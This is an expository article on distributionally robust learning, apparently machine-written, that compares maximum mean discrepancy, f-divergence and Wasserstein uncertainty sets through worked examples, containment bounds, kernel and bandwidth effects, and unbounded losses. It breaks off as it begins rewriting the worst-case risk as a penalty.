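# Maximum mean discrepancy and divergence-based uncertainty sets in distributionally robust learning

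## What is an uncertainty set, and how do the three distances define one?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for training a model, or making any other decision, without knowing exactly which probability distribution future data will follow. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data. DRO instead fixes a set of candidate distributions, called the uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set" in many papers), and selects the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set.

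In machine learning, the uncertainty set is usually a ball containing every distribution within a given distance of the training data. The choice of distance determines which changes in the data the model has to withstand. Most work uses either f-divergences, which compare how likely each outcome is under two distributions, or Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a newer choice, compares two distributions using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are.

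### A game between a learner and an adversary

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training examples (in a supervised problem, inputs together with their labels) and let $\ell(\theta,x)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $x$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,x_i) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}[\ell(\theta,x)],$$

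where $\hat P$, the empirical distribution, puts weight $1/n$ on each example. DRO inserts a maximization:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,x)].$$

One can read this as a two-move game. The learner chooses $\theta$, then an imaginary adversary who knows $\theta$ picks the distribution $Q$ in the uncertainty set with the highest expected loss. That loss is the worst-case risk of $\theta$, which the learner tries to minimize. The uncertainty set is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the distance $D$, centred on the nominal distribution, here $\hat P$.

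ERM and DRO can select different models from the same data. Suppose a company has to choose between two speech recognisers, and its recordings come 95% from adults and 5% from children. Model A gets 4% of adults' words wrong and 20% of children's, while model B gets 6% and 10% wrong. On the company's data, A's average error is 4.8% and B's is 6.2%, so ERM selects A. Now let the adversary raise the children's share to anything up to 20%. It will choose 20%, since both models do worse on children. A's error then rises to 7.2% and B's to 6.8%, so DRO selects B. If the children's share in fact stays at 5%, B's error is 1.4 percentage points higher than A's, and the company did not need the protection.

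The size of the set determines how much protection the learner gets. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a review of the field, place DRO between two older methods. If the set contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimization. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the problem becomes robust optimization, which guards against the worst outcome regardless of how rare it is. A learner at that extreme would judge each speech recogniser by how it performs on the worst conceivable recording. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) therefore requires the distributions in the set to stay consistent with the nominal distribution, because implausible ones produce over-cautious models with poor average performance. It also requires the min-max problem to remain solvable.

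### Sampling error and real change

There are two quite different reasons to distrust the average over the training data, and they call for different radii.

An uncertainty set can protect against sampling error. Even if future data come from the same population $P$ as the training data, a finite sample differs from the population, and a flexible model can fit patterns that exist only in the sample. Suppose the ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P$ is large enough to contain $P$. Then any model's worst-case risk over the ball is at least its true risk, so minimizing the worst-case risk minimizes an upper bound on the true risk. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, call this the DRO generalization principle. As the sample grows, $\hat P$ approaches $P$, so a smaller ball is enough.

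The other reason is that the population may change between training and deployment. More data from the old population would not remove that gap, so the radius has to reflect a judgement about how much the population may change. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes these two cases from each other and from errors that enter during data collection, before training.

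Li (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observes that existing analyses typically give guarantees for the environment that produced the training data, or for the adversarial worst case over the set. Li derives a different guarantee, a bound on the excess loss in the particular shifted environment where the model is used. A proof that DRO generalizes well from a sample does not, on its own, show that it performs well when the population changes.

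The speech recogniser faces the second problem, in a form that recurs throughout this literature. Adults and children still speak the same way, but their shares of the audience have changed. A group shift is a change in the proportions of named groups between training and deployment. Subpopulation shift is a wider term, which covers any case where some part of the training population becomes over-represented at deployment, whether or not anyone has labelled it. A subpopulation shift without named groups would occur if the recogniser sold well to people who talk to it in noisy kitchens, and no one had recorded which training clips came from kitchens. Usage varies, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), for example, applies "subpopulation shift" to any change in subgroup proportions, named or not.

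In symbols, the training distribution is a mixture $\sum_g \pi_g Q_g$ of group distributions $Q_g$ with proportions $\pi_g$. As *ProME* (2026), a method for training without group labels, sets out the problem, the proportions may change at deployment while each $Q_g$ stays fixed. The effect on a given model is then simple arithmetic. If $R_g$ is the model's risk on group $g$, the change in overall risk is

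$$\sum_g \left(\pi_g^{\text{test}}-\pi_g^{\text{train}}\right) R_g .$$

According to *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the change in average risk depends on how far the proportions move, how much the group risks differ, and whether the move is toward the harder groups or away from them. For recogniser A, the share of children rises by 15 points and the gap between the groups is 16 points, which gives the increase of 2.4 points. If a model had equal risk on every group, its average risk would not change under such a shift. The example uses the same proportions as a simulation in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), where two latent groups go from 95% and 5% of the 3,000 training cases to 80% and 20% of the 5,000 test cases.

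If the groups have labels, the learner can use them directly, as in Group DRO, which minimizes the highest average loss among labelled groups. Without labels, the learner can still build an uncertainty set from a distance, provided the likely shifts are small under that distance.

### f-divergences: comparing densities

An f-divergence starts from the density ratio $r(x)=\frac{dQ}{dP}(x)$, the number of times likelier $x$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. It passes the ratio through a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and averages over $P$:

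$$D_f(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[f(r(x))\right].$$

When $Q=P$ the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Three choices of $f$ cover most of what follows:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: $f(t)=t\log t$, which makes $D_f$ the average of $\log r(x)$ under $Q$.
- χ²-divergence: $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, the mean squared departure of the ratio from 1.
- Total variation: $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to any single event.

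Some authors omit the factor of one half in total variation, which doubles its values. KL and χ² depend on the order of their arguments; here the adversary's distribution always comes first.

For a group shift, the ratio is easy to find. In the speech example, the ratio is $0.80/0.95\approx 0.84$ for every adult recording and $0.20/0.05=4$ for every child's recording, so KL is about 0.14, χ² is about 0.47 and total variation is 0.15. χ² is the largest of the three mostly because it squares the excess weight on the small group.

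If $Q$ puts mass where $P$ puts none, the ratio between them is not finite there, so KL and χ² are infinite. Total variation never exceeds 1 (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). In all three formulas, the position of a data point matters only through the ratio at that point. The distance between points has no effect, so shuffling the points around the space, and moving the mass of $P$ and $Q$ with them, would not change any f-divergence.

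### Wasserstein distance: the cost of moving mass

The 1-Wasserstein distance does depend on where the points are. It requires a distance $d(x,x')$ between data points, and it treats the two distributions as two piles of sand. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other. Moving an amount $m$ over a distance $d$ costs $m\times d$, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

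$$W_1(Q,P)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\left[d(x,x')\right].$$

Formally, a plan is a joint distribution of $x$ and $x'$ whose marginals are $Q$ and $P$. The transport cost can be finite even if the two distributions have no points in common. But the user has to supply $d$, and the right choice for images or text is far from obvious. Staib and Jegelka complained in 2019 that work on Wasserstein DRO had rarely used anything beyond slight variations of Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance.

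### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

MMD replaces the distance between points with a similarity score. A kernel is a symmetric function $k(x,x')$ that is positive definite, which means that $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)\ge 0$ for any points $x_i$ and any real weights $a_i$. The commonest is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with bandwidth $\sigma$. It is 1 for identical points, about 0.61 for points one bandwidth apart and about 0.14 at two bandwidths.

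Hold one argument fixed and $k(x,\cdot)$ is a function: for the Gaussian kernel, a bump centred at $x$. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, written $\mathcal H$. The norm of a sum $f=\sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$ is given by $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)$. The space has an inner product with the reproducing property, $\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle=f(x)$, so evaluating a function at a point amounts to taking an inner product with a bump. From this and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it follows that, for a Gaussian kernel,

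$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}.$$

A function that changes a lot between two points that are similar under the kernel must therefore have a large RKHS norm. In this sense, the norm measures roughness at the scale of the kernel.

The mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is the average bump, $\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[k(x,\cdot)]$. It packs a whole distribution into one element of $\mathcal H$, and the expectation of any function in the space becomes an inner product: $\mathbb{E}_P[f]=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle$. MMD is the distance between two such embeddings, and it has an equivalent form as a supremum:

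$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|_{\mathcal H}=\sup_{\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\right).$$

The right-hand side is the largest difference between the two averages that a function in the unit ball of the RKHS can produce. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used this quantity to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They call the $f$ that attains this maximum the witness function, and it is $\mu_P-\mu_Q$ rescaled to norm 1. In one of their illustrations, $P$ is a Gaussian and $Q$ is a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

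Squaring the norm and multiplying out leaves three averages of kernel values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')],$$

with $x,x'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$. In words: the average similarity within $P$, plus the average similarity within $Q$, minus twice the average similarity between them. To estimate it from two samples one computes the same averages over pairs of sample points. Leaving out the pairs that match a point with itself makes the estimate of the square unbiased, at the price that it can come out slightly negative. With samples of size $m$ and $n$ the work grows as $(m+n)^2$.

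This estimate of MMD doesn't use densities, which is a practical advantage over KL. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, point out that a standard estimator of KL from samples can converge arbitrarily slowly and becomes harder to implement as the dimension grows. Computing the Wasserstein distance between two samples requires solving a linear program, while MMD has the closed form above.

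The kernel determines whether MMD can distinguish every pair of different distributions. With the linear kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ on the real line, MMD compares only means, so it is zero between any two normal distributions centred at zero, whatever their variances. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is zero between any two distributions that share a mean and variance. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

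The supremum form also shows that MMD and the 1-Wasserstein distance are both integral probability metrics. Such a metric is the largest difference in expectation between two distributions that any test function in a chosen class can produce. The two differ only in the class, which is the functions with slope at most 1 for 1-Wasserstein and the unit ball of the RKHS for MMD. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this to put both kinds of uncertainty set into one framework. Total variation is also an integral probability metric, with test functions that take values between −½ and ½. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that, apart from a trivial case, it is the only f-divergence that is one.

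### Two changes to a two-point distribution

A two-point example makes the differences easy to see. Let $P$ put probability ½ on the point 0 and ½ on the point 1, and take a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. We compare two changes to $P$. The first moves the point 1 to 1.1 without changing the probabilities. The second keeps both points in place but changes the probabilities to 0.25 on 0 and 0.75 on 1.

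| Change to P | KL | χ² | Total variation | 1-Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the point 1 to 1.1 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Reweight to (0.25, 0.75) | 0.131 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.222 |

After the move, half the mass is at 1.1, where $P$ has none, so KL and χ² are infinite. Total variation is 0.5 because the two distributions share only half their mass. The optimal transport plan moves the other half a distance of 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance is $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. For MMD, the bumps at 0 cancel, leaving half the difference between a bump at 1 and a bump at 1.1. Since $k(1,1.1)\approx0.995$, the squared MMD is $\tfrac14(2-2\times0.995)\approx0.0025$, and MMD is about 0.050.

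The reweighted distribution has density ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. KL is $0.25\log0.5+0.75\log1.5\approx0.131$, and χ² is the average of $(-0.5)^2$ and $0.5^2$, or 0.25. A quarter of the mass must move from 0 to 1, so the Wasserstein distance is also 0.25. The three averages in the MMD formula are 0.803 within $P$, 0.852 within the reweighted distribution and 0.803 between the two, so the squared MMD is about 0.049 and the MMD is about 0.222.

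Under the f-divergences, the move is the larger change, and under KL and χ² it is infinite. Under Wasserstein and MMD, it is smaller by a factor of four or five. The test functions explain the last three columns. Between 1 and 1.1, a function with slope at most 1 can change by at most 0.1, a function in the unit ball of this RKHS by just under 0.1, and a function bounded between −½ and ½ by 1. Between 0 and 1, the corresponding figures are 1, 0.887 and 1. Multiplying these figures by the mass involved, a half in the first case and a quarter in the second, gives the values in the table.

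Unlike the Wasserstein distance, MMD stops growing when mass moves far enough. If the point 1 moves to 11 instead, the Wasserstein distance rises to 5, while MMD levels off at about 0.707. The kernel value between the two points is already almost zero, so moving the mass further has almost no effect. MMD also depends on the kernel's bandwidth. With $\sigma=0.1$, the original small move has an MMD of 0.444 and the reweighting 0.354, which reverses their order. Under such a narrow kernel, 1 and 1.1 are substantially dissimilar, and MMD behaves more like total variation. The radius of an MMD ball therefore doesn't determine which distributions are in it unless the kernel and its bandwidth are also specified.

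The better ranking depends on the application. Sensor drift of a few per cent resembles the move, while a new mix of customers resembles the reweighting, which a KL ball of modest radius describes fairly well.

### Where the three kinds of set came from

The min-max idea is older than any of these balls. In his 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, Herbert Scarf looked for the order quantity with the best worst-case expected profit over all demand distributions with a given mean and variance. For decades, most uncertainty sets likewise fixed a few moments of the distribution. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, the name "distributionally robust optimization" became standard after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye used it for such problems in 2010.

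Very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some that the data make implausible, no matter how much data there is. Daniel Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason for using balls around a reference distribution, which the user can shrink as data accumulate. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced f-divergence balls in 2013. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal had studied a transport-based set in 2007, for portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. But Wasserstein sets spread mainly in the later 2010s, after Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani, Kuhn and others turned the problem with continuous data into a finite convex program.

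Staib and Jegelka added MMD balls in 2019. They objected that a KL or χ² ball around a finite sample contains only reweightings of that sample, and that Wasserstein sets are computationally demanding and need restrictive assumptions. Zhu and colleagues then extended the construction to more general sets in an RKHS. One special case is Scarf's kind of set. With a polynomial kernel of degree two and a radius of zero, the uncertainty set consists of every distribution with the same first two moments as the data.

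## Which distributions does an MMD set contain that a divergence set leaves out?

Staib and Jegelka's objection to KL and χ² balls depends on how fast the function $f$ grows. If the adversary puts a small mass $m$ in a region where the nominal distribution has mass $s$, the density ratio there is $t=m/s$, and the region adds $s\,f(t)=m\,f(t)/t$ to the divergence. For KL, $f(t)/t$ equals $\log t$, and for χ² it is roughly $t$. Both grow without limit as $s$ shrinks to zero, so mass outside the nominal support makes either divergence infinite.

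Around $n$ distinct data points, then, every distribution in a KL or χ² ball has the form $Q=\sum_i w_i\delta_{x_i}$, where $\delta_{x_i}$ is a point mass at $x_i$ and the weights sum to one. The ball limits only the weights:

$$\text{KL: }\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)\le\rho,\qquad \chi^2\text{: } n\sum_i\left(w_i-\tfrac1n\right)^2\le\rho.$$

A continuous population distribution gives probability zero to any finite set of points, so it lies outside the divergence ball around the empirical distribution at every radius, however much data the learner collects. If the population has only finitely many outcomes and all of them appear in the sample, the population distribution is a reweighting of the sample, and a large enough ball contains it.

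Putting all the weight on one of the $n$ training examples gives a KL of $\log n$ and a χ² of $n-1$, the largest values any reweighting can reach. Once the radius reaches that value, the worst-case risk is the largest training loss, and increasing the radius further has no effect. The same limit appears in a simulated newsvendor problem in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's KL methods centred each ball on 50 simulated scenarios, and its test performance stopped changing once the radius passed $\log 50\approx3.9$.

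Some f-divergence sets contain distributions that put mass on unseen points. As $t$ grows, $f(t)/t$ approaches ½ for total variation and 1 for KL with its arguments reversed, so this mass adds only a finite amount to the divergence. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the DRO literature excludes these distributions by adding a restriction to the nominal support. Even without that restriction, neither divergence gives a useful set that contains a continuous population distribution. Such a distribution gives each training point zero probability, which makes reversed KL infinite. Its total variation from a finite sample is 1, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution.

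An MMD ball can contain distributions that put mass on points outside the data. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a single data point at 0 and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sqrt2$. A KL ball around this one-point distribution contains no other distribution, because distributions in a KL ball can only reweight observed points. An MMD ball of radius $\sqrt{2-2/e}\approx1.12$ also contains the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2, whose MMD from the data is 0.56. The loss $\max(|x|-1,\,0)$ is 0 at the data point and 1 at the unseen point. A learner who checked only the training data would therefore estimate the worst-case risk as 0, but over the MMD ball it is at least ½.

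As in the two-point example, moving probability mass a short distance generally changes the distribution only slightly in MMD. *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) shows that a point mass that moves towards another converges to it in MMD whenever the kernel is bounded and continuous. For the Gaussian kernel, moving every data point by at most $s$ changes the distribution by an MMD of at most $s/\sigma$. More generally, MMD for this kernel is at most $W_1/\sigma$, so a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon\sigma$ fits inside an MMD ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

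### Containment runs one way

A bounded kernel limits how far apart two distributions can be in MMD. Let $\kappa^2$ be the largest value of $k(x,x)$ on the domain, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Every mean embedding has norm at most $\kappa$, so by the triangle inequality any two distributions are at most $2\kappa$ apart. Zhu and colleagues use this argument to bound the diameter of the set of distributions by 2 for the Gaussian kernel. A tighter bound is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, because Gaussian kernel values are never negative. In the formula for squared MMD, the average similarity between the two distributions is therefore at least 0, and the average similarity within each is at most 1, so squared MMD is at most 2. Two point masses come arbitrarily close to this bound when they are far enough apart. At a radius of $\sqrt2$, the ball contains every distribution on the domain, and DRO becomes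 plain robust optimization.

The diameter also gives the relation to total variation. To turn $P$ into $Q$, one removes a mass equal to their total variation from some places and adds it in others. The change in the mean embedding is that mass times the difference between two embeddings, which is no longer than the diameter. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, this gives

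$$\mathrm{MMD}(Q,P)\;\le\;2\kappa\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\;\le\;\kappa\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}.$$

A KL ball of radius $\rho$ thus lies inside an MMD ball of radius $\kappa\sqrt{2\rho}$. For a χ² ball, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in place of Pinsker's gives an MMD radius of $\kappa\sqrt\rho$. When the kernel is non-negative, the factor multiplying total variation drops from $2\kappa$ to $\sqrt2\,\kappa$, and the KL ball fits inside an MMD ball of radius $\kappa\sqrt{\rho}$. The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) defines total variation on a scale from 0 to 2, which halves the factor in front of it.

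The reweighted coin from the previous section, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 instead of ½ and ½, has a KL divergence of 0.131. This bounds its MMD by 0.51, or by 0.36 with the sharper constant, but the actual MMD is 0.22.

The same reasoning covers contamination at deployment. If a fraction $\eta$ of future data comes from an arbitrary distribution $R$, the new distribution is $(1-\eta)P+\eta R$ and its MMD from $P$ is $\eta\|\mu_R-\mu_P\|$. Chen and colleagues bound this by $2\kappa\eta$; for a Gaussian kernel it is at most $\sqrt2\,\eta$. An MMD ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains every mixture in which up to 7% of the mass has gone anywhere at all. A KL ball around the data contains none of these mixtures if $R$ puts any mass on unseen points. (Contamination of the training data, which moves the centre of the ball, is a different problem.)

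A small MMD does not guarantee a small total variation distance or KL divergence. Moving every data point slightly can keep MMD close to zero while making total variation 1 and KL infinite. So no MMD ball of positive radius with a continuous kernel fits inside a KL ball around the same data, at least when the data lie in a continuous space. *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) concludes that a large estimated MMD shows that two distributions differ substantially in total variation, but a small one is much weaker evidence that they are alike.

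The containment is not a point in favour of MMD. A learner can protect against every reweighting with KL up to 0.131 by using a Gaussian-kernel MMD ball of radius 0.36, but that ball also contains every distribution that moves a quarter of the mass to the worst point in the domain. If the learner expects only the proportions to change, most of the set covers shifts that will not happen, and the chosen model will be more cautious than it needs to be.

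### What counts as near depends on the kernel

A linear kernel compares only means, so an MMD ball of radius zero around $N(0,1)$ contains $N(0,v^2)$ for every $v$. If a model has loss $x^2$, its expected loss under $N(0,v^2)$ is $v^2$, so the worst-case risk is infinite even at radius zero. The second-order polynomial kernel $(1+xx')^2$ fixes the expected value of $x^2$, but the fourth moment can still be arbitrarily large. More generally, Zhu and colleagues note that a small RKHS forces the learner to guard against a large set of distributions. In the extreme case, an RKHS that contains only the zero function cannot distinguish any two distributions, so the set contains all of them.

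Kernels that separate all distributions, as the Gaussian does, go by the name "characteristic", and Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, found a simple test for it. For a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on $x-x'$, squared MMD is a weighted average of squared differences between Fourier transforms:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\int|\phi_P(\omega)-\phi_Q(\omega)|^2\,\Lambda(d\omega),$$

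where $\phi_P$ is the Fourier transform (characteristic function) of $P$, and the weights $\Lambda$ come from the Fourier transform of the kernel. The kernel is characteristic exactly when $\Lambda$ gives weight to every part of the frequency range. For the Gaussian kernel in one dimension, $\Lambda$ is a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$, so every frequency counts, but high ones count for almost nothing.

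A characteristic kernel gives any two different distributions a positive MMD, but that MMD can be very small. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of characteristic kernels, substantially different distributions can be arbitrarily close in MMD if they differ at high enough frequencies. For example, suppose we multiply a standard normal density by $1+\sin(\nu x)$ and use a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. At $\nu=1$, the χ²-divergence from the normal is 0.43 and the MMD is 0.32. At $\nu=6$, the χ²-divergence is 0.50, but the MMD is only 0.0013. A model with loss $1+\sin(6x)$ has an average loss of 1 under the normal distribution and 1.5 under the $\nu=6$ distribution. An MMD ball of radius 0.01 around the normal contains this second distribution, while a χ² ball needs a radius of 0.5 to contain it.

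On an unbounded domain, a characteristic kernel may not keep mass from escaping to infinity. Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and Bernhard Schölkopf claimed in 2018 that convergence in MMD is equivalent to convergence in distribution for every bounded, continuous, characteristic kernel. Two years later, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this claim, showing that a kernel whose functions vanish at infinity must also separate all finite signed measures. Otherwise, a sequence of distributions can spread out towards infinity while its MMD from some fixed distribution goes to zero. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition, but many of the Stein kernels that statisticians use to check sample quality do not.

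### Bandwidth

The two extremes of the bandwidth are worth working out, because both make a fixed radius nearly meaningless.

As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the kernel becomes 1 for identical points and 0 for all others. For a reweighting of $n$ distinct data points, MMD then tends to $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$, so an MMD ball restricted to those points becomes a χ² ball. For any continuous distribution, MMD tends to $1/\sqrt n$ wherever the distribution lies, because the average similarity within the data is $1/n$ and the other two terms of the MMD formula vanish. With 10,000 examples this limit is 0.01, so a ball of radius 0.02 contains any fixed continuous distribution on the domain once $\sigma$ is small enough, including distributions that have nothing to do with the data.

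As $\sigma$ goes to infinity, the kernel takes nearly the same value on every pair of points, so the MMD between any two distributions shrinks to zero. On a bounded domain, the MMD is then approximately the distance between the two means divided by $\sigma$. A ball of fixed radius therefore eventually contains every distribution on the domain, while a ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma$ ends up constraining only the mean, as with the linear kernel.

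Practitioners usually choose an intermediate bandwidth with the median heuristic, which sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of data points. A typical pair then has a similarity of about 0.61. Zhu and colleagues used this rule in their least-squares experiments. It adapts to the overall spread of the data, which may have little to do with the shifts that matter. In housing data with income in dollars and the number of rooms as raw features, the median distance might be 20,000, almost all of it from income. Adding three rooms to every house then produces a distribution within an MMD of 0.00015 of the original, so practically any ball contains that shift. Rescaling the features first would give a very different uncertainty set at the same radius.

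### Labels

In supervised learning, a kernel that uses only the inputs usually gives an undesirable uncertainty set, because MMD then compares only the input distributions. Even at radius zero, the ball contains the original inputs with every label changed, so the adversary can choose labels that make every prediction of a classifier wrong.

Staib and Jegelka avoid this in their regression analysis by assuming that a fixed function $h$ supplies the labels, so that $y_i=h(x_i)$ and a label can change only if the adversary moves its input. The alternative is to use a kernel on pairs of input and label, for example the input kernel multiplied by 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they differ. With this kernel, flipping a fraction $m$ of binary labels gives an MMD of $\sqrt2\,m\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average similarity among the inputs whose labels changed. Flipping 5% of the labels gives an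 MMD of 0.071 if those inputs are nearly identical, but only 0.035 if their average similarity is 0.25. An MMD set of a given radius therefore allows more label errors when they are scattered than when they are concentrated among similar inputs, which may not suit every application.

A KL or χ² ball can only reweight the pairs in the training data, so each input keeps the label or labels it had there.

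### Losses that grow without limit

The main weakness of MMD sets is that their worst-case risk can be infinite, which follows from the bounded diameter. With a bounded kernel, moving a fraction $\eta$ of the mass gives a distribution within MMD $2\kappa\eta$ of the original, however far the mass moves. The adversary can therefore fix $\eta=\varepsilon/(2\kappa)$ and move that mass to points with ever larger losses without leaving the ball. If the loss is unbounded above on the domain, the worst-case risk is infinite for every radius $\varepsilon>0$. For example, with squared error, a Gaussian kernel and a radius of 0.01, about 0.7% of the mass can move anywhere. Moving it to where the model is off by 1,000 adds about 7,000 to the expected loss, and to where the model is off by 10,000, about 700,000. If every model's loss is unbounded in this way, every model has infinite worst-case risk,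 and DRO gives no basis for choosing between them.

Total variation balls have the same problem when they admit unseen points, as Chen and colleagues show. KL and χ² balls around a finite sample avoid it, because their worst-case risk cannot exceed the largest training loss. Around a continuous nominal distribution, however, the worst-case risk over a KL ball is finite only if the expectation of $e^{t\ell}$ is finite for some $t>0$, a condition that fails when the loss has heavy tails. In the newsvendor simulation, where demand had heavy tails, one KL method performed worse at large radii as the number of simulated scenarios rose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rare extreme draws, which made the method's decisions overly cautious.

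One remedy is a bounded domain. Zhu and colleagues assume a compact domain and a loss without upward jumps in the limit (formally, upper semicontinuous), so that the loss has a maximum there. For images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, this bound excludes no valid images. For other data, the size of the domain limits the worst-case loss, as the radius does. In the squared-error example, the free 0.7% of mass adds at most 0.7 if errors cannot exceed 10, and about 70 if they can reach 100. The choice of domain can matter as much as the choice of $\varepsilon$. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 0.5, large enough to let 35% of the mass go anywhere, but limited the domain to images within 0.5 of a training image at every pixel.

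Choosing the domain by a rule of thumb is risky. Chen and colleagues describe a distribution in ten or more dimensions that puts all its mass on the coordinate axes, at distance 1 from the origin. A box of three standard deviations in each direction contains none of it. Their method replaces the MMD ball with a contamination set on a region learned from data. They fit the shape of an ellipsoid or box on one part of the sample, then enlarge it until it holds the required share of the points in the other part, plus a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 points in the second part and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so they can certify a region that misses as little as 4.3% of the population. The adversary may place contamination only inside the region, and a separate assumption on the moments of the loss controls the effect of the population outside it.

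Wasserstein sets address the problem by limiting the product of the mass moved and the distance it moves. At radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary can move a mass of at most $\varepsilon/s$ over a distance $s$. If the loss has slope at most $L$, each unit of mass gains at most $Ls$, so the total gain is at most $L\varepsilon$ even on an unbounded domain. Squared error grows faster, so moving a mass of $\varepsilon/s$ over a distance $s$ gains roughly $\varepsilon s$, which grows without bound as $s$ increases. The learner then has to limit mass times squared distance instead. The transport sets that Kuhn and colleagues survey allow this choice.

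An unbounded kernel can do the same for MMD. Adding the polynomial kernel $(1+xx')^2$ to a Gaussian one gives an RKHS that contains $x^2$ with norm at most 1, so no distribution in the ball can raise the expected value of $x^2$ by more than $\varepsilon$. However, MMD is then undefined for some distributions, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show is true of any unbounded kernel. This is mostly a benefit here, because the excluded distributions are those with infinite variance.

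## How does the worst case become a penalty the learner can minimize?

A model's worst-case risk is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, and the learner has to minimize that maximum over all models. This is usually done by finding a formula for the maximum, or an upper bound on it, that involves only the loss function and the training data. The result is often the average training loss plus a penalty. In that case DRO is a form of regularization, and we can read from the penalty which models a given uncertainty set discourages. To derive the penalty, we fix the model $\theta$ and write $\ell(x)$ for its loss on $x$.

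### Average loss plus the norm of the loss

Suppose first that the loss $\ell$ belongs to the RKHS of the kernel. The expected loss under any distribution $Q$ is then the inner product of $\ell$ with the mean embedding $\mu_Q$, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\langle \ell,\mu_Q\rangle$. The adversary therefore looks for the embedding $\mu_Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_{\hat P}$ that has the largest inner product with $\ell$.

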